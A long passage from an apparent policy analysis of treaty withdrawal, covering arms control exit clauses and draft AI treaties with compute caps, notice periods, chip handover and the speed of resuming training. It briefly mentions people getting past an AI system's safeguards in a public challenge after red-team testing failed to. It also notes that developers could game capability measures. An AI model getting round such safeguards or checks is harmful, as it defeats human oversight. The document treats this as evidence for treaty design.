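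His total also includes many routine exits. A state that ratifies a revised labour convention often leaves the old version automatically, and governments sometimes withdraw from treaties that no longer matter to them. Helfer expects withdrawals from arms control treaties to be among the most consequential, especially when a superpower or an outcast state is the one leaving. Because the 3.5% figure includes so many harmless exits and omits the two-party nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, it is a poor guide to how likely a state is to leave a treaty that limits its weapons.

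Even the general rate of exit depends on the counting method. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, found 1,430 withdrawals against 74,255 ratifications from 1945 to 2010, which is under 2%. The six additional years cannot explain why Schmidt's count of ratifications is more than twice as high, so the two scholars must have counted them differently. Schmidt classed only 572 of the withdrawals as unilateral, meaning that one state left while the others remained bound.

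### How the treaties between Washington and Moscow ended

For arms control, the more useful comparison is with the few treaties in which the two nuclear superpowers limited their missiles, warheads and missile defences.

| Treaty | Signed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Interim agreement on offensive missiles | 1972 | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II | 1979 | Never entered into force |
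| INF Treaty | 1987 | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START | 1991 | Expired in 2009 |
| START II | 1993 | Never entered into force |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | 2002 | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START | 2010 | Expired in 2026 |

Six of the eight treaties took effect, and the United States withdrew from two of them. That rate of one third is nearly ten times Helfer's 3.5%, although six treaties are too few to yield a reliable rate. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia gave notice of withdrawal from any of the six. Three of the six expired, so a count of withdrawals leaves out the most common way these limits ended, as well as the two treaties that never took effect.

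### How long states make each other wait

Helfer cites a random sample of 142 treaties from Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010). Most of them are bilateral, so the sample covers treaties that his own count does not. According to Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*, 60% of the sample had an exit clause, and the most common notice periods were twelve months and six months. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) reports that 70% of her later sample had an exit clause. In that sample, 19% of agreements had an escape clause, which lets a state temporarily set aside some of its obligations while it remains a party, and some agreements had both. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, had no exit clause, escape clause or end date.

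Koremenos and Nau argue that the length of the wait depends on the problem the treaty has to solve. In an enforcement problem, each party would gain by cheating while the others complied. Treaties that address this problem tend to have longer notice periods, which give the other parties time to adjust. In a commitment problem, a government worries that it or a successor will later be tempted to abandon a policy it now thinks wise. Treaties that address this one more often have a long initial period during which nobody may leave. The Paris Agreement had both a three-year initial bar and a twelve-month notice period.

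Arms control treaties tend to have short notice periods, although on this theory they should be long, because arms control is a textbook enforcement problem. Of the ten arms treaties whose exit terms appear in the first section, five require about three months' notice and three require six. Only the Washington Naval Treaty and the 2017 nuclear ban require a year or more. The most likely reason is that a government that fears for its country's survival will not agree to wait long, even if it would like its rivals to. Negotiators also had a three-month clause from 1963 to copy.

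Longer notice sometimes changes the outcome. The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court requires a year's notice. Burundi, South Africa and the Gambia all gave notice in 2016, but *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) records that only Burundi left. The Gambia revoked its notice after a change of government, and South Africa did so after a court ruled that ministers had needed parliament's approval. Governments can also use the notice period to bargain. The United States once gave notice to leave the Warsaw Convention on air travel, won the higher limits on airlines' liability that it wanted, and withdrew the notice. Because Helfer's count omits revoked notices, it understates how often states use an exit clause.

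### What leaving costs

Scholars disagree about how leaving a treaty affects a state's relations with other governments. If reputation matters, every government that sees the exit should trust the leaver less. If treaties only reflect interests and power, the exit itself should change nothing, because relations had already soured. Schmidt proposed that exit damages the leaver's relations with its former treaty partners in particular, because they experienced the broken commitment and bear its consequences.

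To test this, Schmidt took the 222 unilateral exits that were not follow-ups to an earlier one and counted "joins", the treaties a state ratifies each year to which the leaver already belongs. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in joins among the remaining members with the change among outsiders over the same period. In Schmidt's invented example, two remaining members averaged 1.5 joins each before the exit and 0.5 after it, a fall of 1. Four outsiders averaged 1 join each before and 0.5 after, a fall of 0.5. The outsiders' fall represents what would have happened without the exit, so the exit accounts for the remaining 0.5 of the members' fall.

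The comparison works only if members and outsiders were alike to begin with, so Schmidt matched each member with outsiders that had similar trade, military power, political systems and earlier treaty ties with the country that left. Before the exit, trends in joining treaties were similar in the two groups.

Over the seven years after an exit, members' joins fell by 7.9% relative to outsiders'. The gap was 5.3% after one year and 9.8% after four. Schmidt reports the same average in the published article. Outsiders did not change their behaviour, which counts against a general reputation for unreliability. When Schmidt moved the exit date two years earlier in the test, there was no drop, so the decline does not seem to have started before the announcement. Schmidt also found that exits that attracted more public attention had larger effects.

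The effect is small. For an average treaty with about 25 remaining members, Schmidt calculates that those members would ratify a total of 339 treaties alongside the leaver in seven years instead of 368, or roughly one fewer per member. The count weights a fisheries agreement the same as a weapons ban.

The evidence on arms control is especially thin. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, and Schmidt left out bilateral treaties because the records rarely show which side ended them. The test also misses states that stop complying without giving notice. Schmidt still finds that exits from security and economic treaties reduce cooperation on other subjects, while exits from human rights and environmental treaties do not. A case study of France is consistent with this. In 1966 France left the NATO agreement on the legal status of allied troops stationed in member countries. Its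 allies had known that it intended to leave, but they were still angry and tried to punish it.

Helfer argues that a state that leaves treaties openly, rarely and with a plausible reason harms its reputation less than one that breaks them. Schmidt's results are compatible with this, since they concern lawful exits almost entirely and show modest harm. They also fit Ahlstrom's observation that neither the United States nor North Korea suffered for withdrawing. A loss of that size, one fewer treaty per partner in seven years, would not restrain a government that believes its security is at stake. A two-party treaty is different because the other party can retaliate directly, as Russia did when it dropped START II the day after the ABM Treaty ended.

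A member's exit can even strengthen the treaty. In later work, Schmidt finds that the remaining members reform it faster to keep cooperating, while negotiations elsewhere with the member that left become harder.

### What predicts departure

Schmidt concentrated on initial exits because von Borzyskowski and Vabulas had found that one state's departure makes others more likely to follow. They studied about 200 departures from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945. Besides contagion, the strongest predictor was a growing distance between a state's foreign policy and that of the other members, followed by levels of democracy in the country and in the organisation. Nationalism explained little, although commentators often blame it for recent exits.

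Both main predictors fit some of the weapons cases. Japan had already broken with the other naval powers over China when it gave notice. The landmine exits look like contagion, although a shared threat may also explain them. A state can leave an organisation such as UNESCO without giving its neighbours any reason to rearm, but each departure from a weapons ban makes the remaining members less safe, so contagion could be stronger there.

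In *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, Arias considers waves of withdrawal unlikely. She argues that when the United States leaves an agreement, global public support for it remains largely intact, and she expects the Paris Agreement to carry on. Its remaining members have little reason to follow the United States out, since leaving would not spare them most of the harm from American emissions.

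### States that came back

Outside arms control, states that leave a treaty often rejoin. In the 1950s Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, and the Soviet Union and eight of its allies left the World Health Organization. In 1965 Indonesia left the United Nations. None of the three organisations then had an exit clause. All the states rejoined within a few years, and each organisation agreed to treat the absence as a pause in participation. Helfer notes that the returning states paid part of the dues they had missed.

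The United States has used exit to get its way. It left UNESCO in 1984 and returned in 2003, after the agency had dealt with its complaints. It left again in 2018, rejoined in 2023, and announced a third departure in July 2025. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that organisations tend to survive the departure of an economically powerful state, often because they reform, the state returns, or both. Losing founding members is more dangerous for an organisation. An earlier version of the study, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which covers 1815 to 2014, also reports that the risk of collapse rises with the share of members that leave.

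The best-known return is that of the United States, which rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021. Huikuri (2023) credits the exit clause with muting the effect of the withdrawal, and notes that the government promised to keep its commitments while it waited to leave. But the quick return depended on an election that President Trump could have won. He could also have left faster by withdrawing from the parent treaty, the 1992 Framework Convention on Climate Change, which requires only a year's notice. A state that leaves the Convention automatically leaves the Paris Agreement too.

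Trump announced a second exit from the Paris Agreement on the day he returned to office in January 2025. An initial bar on withdrawal delays only early exits, and the agreement's three-year bar, which ran from its entry into force in 2016, had expired in 2019. Only the twelve months' notice applied, and the United States left in January 2026.

Some states try to rejoin a treaty on better terms. Helfer mentions Caribbean governments that left a human rights treaty and then tried to ratify it again with a reservation protecting their use of the death penalty.

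### Rejoining once the technology exists

States that rejoined UNESCO took back their seats and resumed paying dues. The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement, which lets each country set its own emissions target. None of these states had to give up anything it had acquired while outside, but a state that leaves a weapons treaty might acquire weapons it would have to give up to rejoin.

A state that has left a treaty and acquired the banned weapon can return most easily if the treaty was written for countries that already had the weapon. If Poland rejoined the landmine convention with 15 million mines in storage, it would have the usual four years to destroy them, on the same terms as before. Little would have been lost, since mines are easy to make.

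The Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to rejoin. It recognises only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear powers, so North Korea could rejoin only by giving up its bombs. This is possible, since South Africa dismantled a small arsenal before it joined in 1991. Even then, North Korea would keep what its scientists had learned.

Withdrawal does the most damage to treaties that limit how far a technology may advance. The ABM Treaty's ban on testing sea-based defences prevented the two sides from learning whether such defences worked, and a country that has run the tests keeps the results. Once one side has crossed a limit, the others may prefer to raise it, as the remaining naval powers did with battleships in 1938. They may also refuse a freeze that would preserve the departing country's advantage, which is why NATO turned down Putin's proposed moratorium on intermediate-range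 missiles.

Even if a state that left the treaty returned, destroyed every weapon and accepted the old text unchanged, the treaty would protect the other members less than before. Suppose the treaty requires six months' notice and the weapon takes eighteen months to develop, which gives the other members two years' warning. If the returning state, having built the weapon once, could rebuild it in two months, they would have only eight months' warning. To recover the full two years, they would need to extend the notice period to 22 months or slow rebuilding by having factories dismantled under inspection.

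The other parties would therefore have good reason to demand stricter terms than the original ones. The returning state could resist, because it would enter the talks with a weapon they wanted destroyed.

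## Exit terms in draft AI agreements

As of early December 2026, no treaty limited how far a country could develop AI, but researchers had drafted several such agreements. Their notice periods for withdrawal range from four to twelve months, and one draft would make a departing state hand over or destroy its AI chips.

### What governments have agreed so far

On 25 September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare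 how they test advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said in an interview the next day that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Chinese account was vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that neither government has explained what they would contain or when they would apply.

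None of this has exit terms. The military understanding is unwritten, so either government could drop it without giving notice, and the other might not find out. It also covers only how armed forces use AI, so it would not stop anyone from training a more capable model.

Countries in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, agreed in Geneva on 21 November to spend two more years on a possible accord. They did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

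One treaty on AI does have an exit clause. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it sets no caps. Article 35 lets a party withdraw at any time, without giving reasons, by notifying the organisation's secretary general. The withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period, so a notice received on 10 January would end the party's obligations on 1 May. These easy terms do little harm because a government that left could weaken its own citizens' protection but would not gain a weapon or a lead over the others.

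### The 2023 compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti 2023) is an early example of the other kind of draft treaty. Andrea Miotti wrote it while working at Conjecture, an AI company. It would ban governments and companies from developing, possessing or using any AI system that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to develop. Systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal but regulated.

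The exit clause closely follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, including the required statement of extraordinary events, but Miotti doubled the notice period to six months.

A state that withdrew would have no further obligations to the others. It would keep its chips and data centres, could do much of its preparation during the notice period, and could start training at any scale on the day that period ended.

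The draft would also let an international agency lift the cap if the agency had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in most or all fields. But the treaty would only oblige the parties to negotiate about creating this agency. If those talks failed, nobody would have the power to lift the cap on that ground.

A government that thought the danger had passed would then have to withdraw, and the supreme-interests clause fits that case badly. The clause covers events that have put a country in jeopardy, whereas a breakthrough in AI safety would reduce the danger. The government could still argue that doing without advanced AI was itself harming its supreme interests, and nobody could prevent it from doing so, but the argument would be a stretch. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still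 Can*, Miotti (2026) again urged governments to ban superintelligence.

### Leaving without the chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. It has published two versions of a draft treaty to prevent this. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers. The other version is in a paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

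Both versions would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same cap as Miotti's, and put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under international supervision. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips would have to be in a facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to small companies as well as giant data centres. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing AI models on them.

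Article XV of the draft covers withdrawal, and its first half is conventional. The treaty has no end date, and a party may leave under the usual supreme-interests wording. The paper and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article XV* both set the notice period at twelve months. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Miotti's draft require the departing state to describe the extraordinary events, but neither of these versions does.

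The second half has no close precedent in arms control. During the twelve months, the departing state must cooperate with inspectors until they can certify that it will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. This includes giving up all its monitored chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, either by moving them out of the country into approved hands or by making them permanently unusable. The proposals to make states that leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty return nuclear equipment were narrower, since they covered only what other countries had supplied.

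Under Article XV, a state that withdrew would also remain exposed to "Protective Actions", which can include force. Article XII allows any party with credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence to take such actions against it, ranging from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to air strikes on data centres. They are a last resort except in emergencies, must be proportionate, and must stop once the threat has gone. The state that acts must publish its reasons, and the treaty's Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

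Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties "go beyond what we readily find in the historical record". They cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test as a precedent for acting against a former party. The precedent doesn't fully support these duties, because the Council acted under the United Nations Charter, which lets it sanction any member state regardless of which treaties that state has joined or left, whereas Article XII would let a single government decide to attack.

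A treaty may keep some duties in force after a state leaves, so a former party could not easily object to still having them. But most international lawyers hold that states cannot contract out of the ban on aggressive force, even by consenting in advance to being attacked. The draft relies on the right of self-defence instead, but the UN Charter grants that right "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is hard to describe as an armed attack. A government convinced that the model would kill everyone would probably strike anyway and argue about the legality afterwards.

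### Is it a right to leave?

A state that completed the withdrawal process would have less access to AI than it had as a member. Members may run existing models on large clusters under supervision, but a state that had withdrawn would have no large clusters. It would be free of inspections and the treaty's paperwork only after giving up those clusters, and other states could still use force against it if it did what the treaty forbids.

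The terms work worst in the situation that supreme-interests clauses were written for. Suppose China secretly trained a model far above the cap and the United States found out. A violation by another party is a standard example of the extraordinary events these clauses cover. But if the United States gave notice, it would spend the next year handing over its chips while China kept its own, which no American president would choose.

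The president would have better options, such as staying in the treaty and using Protective Actions, or suspending the treaty for material breach, as the United States did with the INF Treaty in 2019. Article XV does not mention suspension, so the general rules of treaty law would apply, and a suspending state would not have to surrender any chips. Any government that wanted to get out and keep its hardware would therefore have a strong incentive to accuse a rival of cheating, whether or not the accusation was true.

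A powerful state might also stop cooperating. North Korea expelled inspectors before it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. To enforce Article XV against the United States or China, the remaining members of an AI treaty would have to threaten a nuclear-armed country. Smaller countries would find it much harder to refuse to cooperate.

### Who would supervise the exit

The website version would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member Executive Council, made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members. A majority could order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal, the other members could outvote it, and the agency would have to approve where US chips went.

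In the paper, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, though it can expand. It decides on challenge inspections by consensus. Nothing in Article XV takes away a departing member's vote, so if the United States withdrew, it could veto a challenge inspection of its own territory during its notice year. Two other provisions partly make up for this. Council members may take part directly in certifying a departing state, and the United States and China each run their own verification programme. China could therefore watch the American chips leave without waiting for the council.

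The paper's version looks easier to negotiate, because neither superpower is likely to let a majority of other countries supervise its disarmament. But it handles a superpower's withdrawal worse, and any other country that left would have to give up its chips on terms set by the United States and China.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* introduces the treaty by warning that its writers are "not well-versed in international law". One of the drafters told a reader online that they did not have much confidence in its withdrawal terms and expected negotiators to fight over them. Scher and colleagues want barriers to withdrawal because one country's exit could set off a race, but they concede that penalties on North Korea did not stop its weapons programme.

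The paper lists stronger measures that the draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters that would let either country permanently disable the other's. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. The most important data centres could be built in third countries, which could seize them if their owner left the agreement. These measures would make Article XV much easier to enforce, because enforcement would depend less on the cooperation of the country leaving. But the switches would also be dangerous in an unrelated crisis, because hospitals, banks and armies might depend on chips that a rival could turn off.

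### Why a state might sign anyway

Most countries would sign to get access to AI chips. Under Article I of the website version, only parties may own AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised, and members would deny these chips to everyone else. A country with no chip industry would lose far more by staying out than by accepting harsh exit terms. The draft assumes that the main chip-making countries have already joined.

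That incentive does not work on the United States or China, which would sign only if they feared superintelligence. Neither could stop it alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A government that believes superintelligence would kill its own citizens has little use for the freedom to leave and build it. It might even want exit to be difficult, so that a successor who took the danger less seriously could not easily restart development. Koremenos and Nau associate this commitment problem with long initial lock-ins.

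Legislators asked to ratify an AI treaty that requires twelve months' notice to withdraw would know that their government's view of AI could change within a year. The 2017 nuclear ban also requires twelve months' notice, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. The United States and China, signing as the two leading AI powers, would probably insist on an easier exit, or at least on keeping their chips.

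### Conditions for raising the cap

States may want to leave an AI treaty because it has failed them or because it has achieved its purpose. Finke (2026) examined how such a treaty should end and found that none of the treaties surveyed, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, defines what would count as achieving its purpose. Their exit articles deal with early withdrawal or fixed dates.

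Finke imagines a compute cap agreed by NATO's members and China. The parties raise the cap in steps, each time a relaxation condition is met, until it no longer restricts anyone. A good condition should satisfy four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy: it should be met only when the risks of AI have really fallen, even if companies with money at stake are trying to meet it on paper.
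2. Preservation of sovereignty: it should leave each state a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
3. Verifiability: everyone should be able to tell whether it has been met.
4. Precedent: earlier treaties should have used something similar with success.

The paper then grades seven approaches.

| Approach | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
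| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the condition to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgments, and some are questionable. The text rates the precedent for having no relaxation condition as low, but the table rates it as medium. The high verifiability rating for "no AI-related incidents" is also hard to accept because, as Finke points out, it may be unclear whether the AI, its user or its manufacturer caused a given harm. A database cited in the paper counted 370 incidents in 2025, so the parties would have to agree on a tolerable number rather than wait for none. Anyone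 who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents on purpose.

Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope, gets the only high grade for accuracy. The parties could appoint a council of experts to judge preparedness and ask it whether lifting the cap would raise the chance of a catastrophe, but governments might not accept the answer. The council could instead check a narrower technical result, such as a mathematical proof that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs.

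Narrow tests are easier to check, but they can also be easier to pass for the wrong reasons. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get past an AI system's safeguards, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a public challenge, several people did so within five days. If passing the first trial had been a condition for raising the cap, governments might have raised it days before learning that the safeguards could be beaten.

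Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recently set a condition of this kind for itself. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), it delayed the main training stage of its next flagship model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then. The delay has a fixed term that can be extended, but the company alone decides whether it has met the condition, and it can change its mind without advance notice.

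Finke also suggests that a cap on what AI systems can do, rather than on the computation used to train them, might not need relaxation conditions. Computation is a proxy for danger that becomes less accurate as algorithms improve, whereas a limit on a system's ability to copy itself without human help, for example, would target the danger directly. OpenAI's leaders proposed something similar in November 2026, when they called for flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Finke concedes, however, that a determined developer could game any existing measure of capability.

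### Five years, then a decision

The recommended treaty would last five years. In that time the parties would set up an organisation to propose relaxation conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If they could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

Finke's proposal is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed mainly to research and agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order, so that the limits come first and the parties decide later when to loosen them. That seems sensible while nobody knows what a good condition for loosening them would look like. But the ranking of criteria then has little influence on the result, because the two parts of the proposal that would work from the first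 day, the time limit and the exit clause, both get a low grade for accuracy.

A bigger weakness is that the treaty expires unless the parties agree to extend it, so a government that wanted the limits gone could refuse every proposed condition and wait. New START ended in much the same way, when the United States did not answer Russia's offer to keep to its limits. An AI treaty could instead continue at the old cap until the parties agreed on conditions. Finke instead suggests letting a chosen group of signatories decide, which would prevent one small country from blocking an extension but would not help if the United States or China refused.

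Finke also worries that companies expecting a fixed-term treaty to lapse would spend its last months preparing for a rush. This objection also applies to the five-year term. The paper does not explain why the term should be five years.

### A notice period based on building times

The same treaty would let a state withdraw for extraordinary events on four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. Signatories should be able to leave the treaty before that country catches up. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt frontier data centre is 12 months, but developers have finished one frontier facility in about four. A signatory that gave notice on the day construction started would therefore be out of the treaty by the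 time the other country could begin training.

The reasoning holds if the signatory notices immediately. If the signatory took two months to find the construction site, it would still be bound for two months after the outsider was ready. A signatory with more skilled engineers and existing data centres could probably make up for that delay.

The scenario also assumes a cap so high that reaching it takes a whole frontier data centre. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP needs a far smaller site, which an outsider could build faster or rent. Under a low cap, four months might be too long by Finke's own method. But if the signatories could track where AI chips went, they would see the threat before construction began and could wait longer, as the paper acknowledges.

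The scenario leaves out the other signatories. They would keep their data centres and chips under this treaty, so any of them could resume large training runs soon after its notice period ended. If China gave notice and cited a threat from a third country, the United States would have about four months' warning before Chinese companies were free to train at any scale. Four months is slightly longer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's three, but fairly short for treaties in general, at the 28th percentile of the 86 notice periods Koremenos and Nau studied.

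### A treaty with no exit clause

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. The paper bases this on "the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty" and on the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The naval treaty is a poor example of a treaty without an exit clause, because it had one, which the paper's own appendix describes and Japan used. But no notice could end the treaty before the last day of 1936, so it is better evidence for a fixed period during which nobody may leave. A five-year treaty without a withdrawal clause would create such a period, and governments might accept that more readily than an indefinite ban with no way out.

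A state might leave because another member cheats, not only because of outsiders. The United States cited cheating by another member when it left the INF Treaty. Without an exit clause, the injured parties would have to rely on material breach, which means proving the violation or at least alleging it publicly.

Finke suggests that a signatory overtaken by an outsider could still invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, which treaty law recognises as a ground for leaving. This would probably fail, because the rule excludes changes that the parties foresaw. The negotiators would have left out the withdrawal clause because they had considered whether an outsider could catch up. Even if they misjudged the risk, they could hardly claim that they had not foreseen it.

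### Short notice and long notice

| Agreement | Duration | Notice period | Reasons | What a departing state gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | No end date | Three months, then until the next month begins | None | Nothing |
| Miotti | No end date | Six months | Statement of extraordinary events | Nothing |
| Scher and colleagues and the MIRI website | Unlimited | Twelve months | Extraordinary events, but no statement | Chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment |
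| Finke | Five years, with a possible two more | Four months | Extraordinary events | Nothing |

A short notice period protects the state that leaves. If that state fears falling behind, a longer wait gives its rival more time to train models while it can't. A long notice period protects the other parties by giving them more time to change the leaving state's mind, verify what it is doing or prepare. Finke designed the clause for a signatory that sees an outsider catching up, while MIRI wrote its clause for the parties that remain when a signatory leaves.

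The drafts differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about outsiders. Scher and colleagues think that a coalition led by the United States and China could deny chips to other countries and, if necessary, destroy their data centres. If that is right, a member never needs to leave to defend itself, and any member that does leave is suspect. Finke deliberately assumes a weaker coalition, where an outsider might still buy enough chips and members cannot switch off one another's hardware.

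The escalator clause of the 1936 naval treaty let parties respond to an outsider's buildup without leaving the treaty. An AI treaty could likewise let its parties raise the cap to the level an outsider had reached while still admitting inspectors. Each party would then still know what the others were training, which it would not after a withdrawal. None of the three proposals has such a clause among its exit terms.

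MIRI would have a reason to refuse an escalator clause. It believes everyone will die no matter who builds superintelligence first, so a member that matched an outsider's training run would only add to the danger. A navy, by contrast, could make itself safer by answering a bigger battleship with one of its own. Governments that expected advanced AI to be like a battleship, powerful but under its owner's control, would want both an escalator clause and a short notice period.

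## How fast AI training could resume after exit

A government that leaves an AI treaty may lawfully train large models again on the day its notice period ends. How soon it can actually do so depends on the chips, data centres and engineers it still has. The delay can be short. When the United States left the INF Treaty, it already owned the missile and launcher that it tested sixteen days later. A state leaving under Miotti's or Finke's draft would likewise still have its chips, but a state leaving under MIRI's draft would have given up its large clusters.

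### The length of a training run

Dividing the FLOP that a training run needs by the rate at which the chips work gives the length of the run:

training time = computation needed ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it reaches in practice. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and one another, so 40% is a reasonable assumption.

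Suppose a state has 200,000 chips, each about as fast as an Nvidia H100 (10¹⁵ operations a second), and a training run needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the cap in the Miotti and MIRI drafts. At 40% utilisation, the chips together do 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and finish the run in about 72 days, less than the three months' notice required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. With 20,000 chips, the same run takes about two years.

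The example is close to current practice. The Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 100,000 chips for probably four to six months. At the chip speed assumed here, 100,000 chips would take just under five months to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's chips are probably faster, so the real run was probably larger.

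The formula gives a minimum time because developers also have to prepare data, test designs on a small scale, fix failures during the run, and refine and evaluate the finished model. A laboratory that kept its staff through the pause could do much of this during the notice period, but one that had let them go would need longer.

### Progress during the pause

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months since 2012, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. The table applies those figures to the example run after a two-year pause.

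| Required computation halves every | Computation still needed | Time on 200,000 chips | Time on 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gains | 100% | 72 days | 723 days |
| 14 months | 30% | 22 days | 220 days |
| 8 months | 12.5% | 9 days | 90 days |
| 5 months | 3.6% | Under 3 days | 26 days |

At the middle estimate, the state with 20,000 chips could do in three months what would have taken it two years when the pause began.

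A pause would probably slow these gains. The estimate covers years in which companies spent more and more on research, and during a pause researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. MIRI's draft would also restrict research on algorithms. But inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that they therefore could not rule out a secret data centre where someone was improving algorithms and training models.

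A state can also make up for a smaller training run by letting the finished model compute for longer on each question. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that cutting training computation by 90% requires roughly 25 times as much computation when the model is used. This works less well on long, difficult tasks. Existing models can also write training material for new ones, and MIRI expects this to become very cheap because the cost of running models is falling quickly. If a treaty allowed ordinary use of existing models and did not control training data, a company could build up a stock of this material during the pause.

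Chips may accumulate too, because a cap on training does not stop companies from buying chips to serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months. At that rate, 20,000 chips become 320,000 in two years, which would cut the example run from 723 days to 45 even without better algorithms.

### What a notice period does to a race

Suppose one state gives notice under a treaty with a notice period of N days. It starts work on the forbidden model when it is free to do so, and needs a breakout time of a days. Its model is ready N + a days after the notice. A rival responds with its own notice d days later, and its breakout time is b, so its model is ready after d + N + b days. The first state's lead is the difference:

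(d + N + b) − (N + a) = d + b − a

If the first state has 200,000 chips and the rival has 100,000, their breakout times for the example run are 72 and 145 days. If the rival takes two weeks to respond, it finishes about 86 days behind, regardless of how much notice the treaty requires.

A longer notice period therefore delays the race without changing who wins it. The extra time still helps with bargaining, and inspectors can use it to count the chips on both sides, so each government knows roughly what a and b are.

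Drafters could remove d by letting one state's notice end the treaty for everyone, as the Washington Naval Treaty did. No state would then gain by leaving first, but any single government could end the pause.

The notice period no longer cancels out when a state prepares in advance. Suppose the treaty forbids large training runs but not the construction of data centres, and that building one takes p months. The first state builds before it gives notice and starts training as soon as its withdrawal takes effect. The rival begins building only when it gives its own notice. If the notice period N is at least as long as the building time, the rival is ready to train when its own withdrawal takes effect, and its delay is still only d. If the notice period is shorter, the rival loses another p − N months.

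Finke cites a building time of 12 months for the largest data centres. With three months' notice, the rival would therefore fall nine months further behind, while twelve months' notice would prevent this. This seems the best argument for a long notice period in an AI treaty. The argument is weaker if the rival already has large data centres running existing models.

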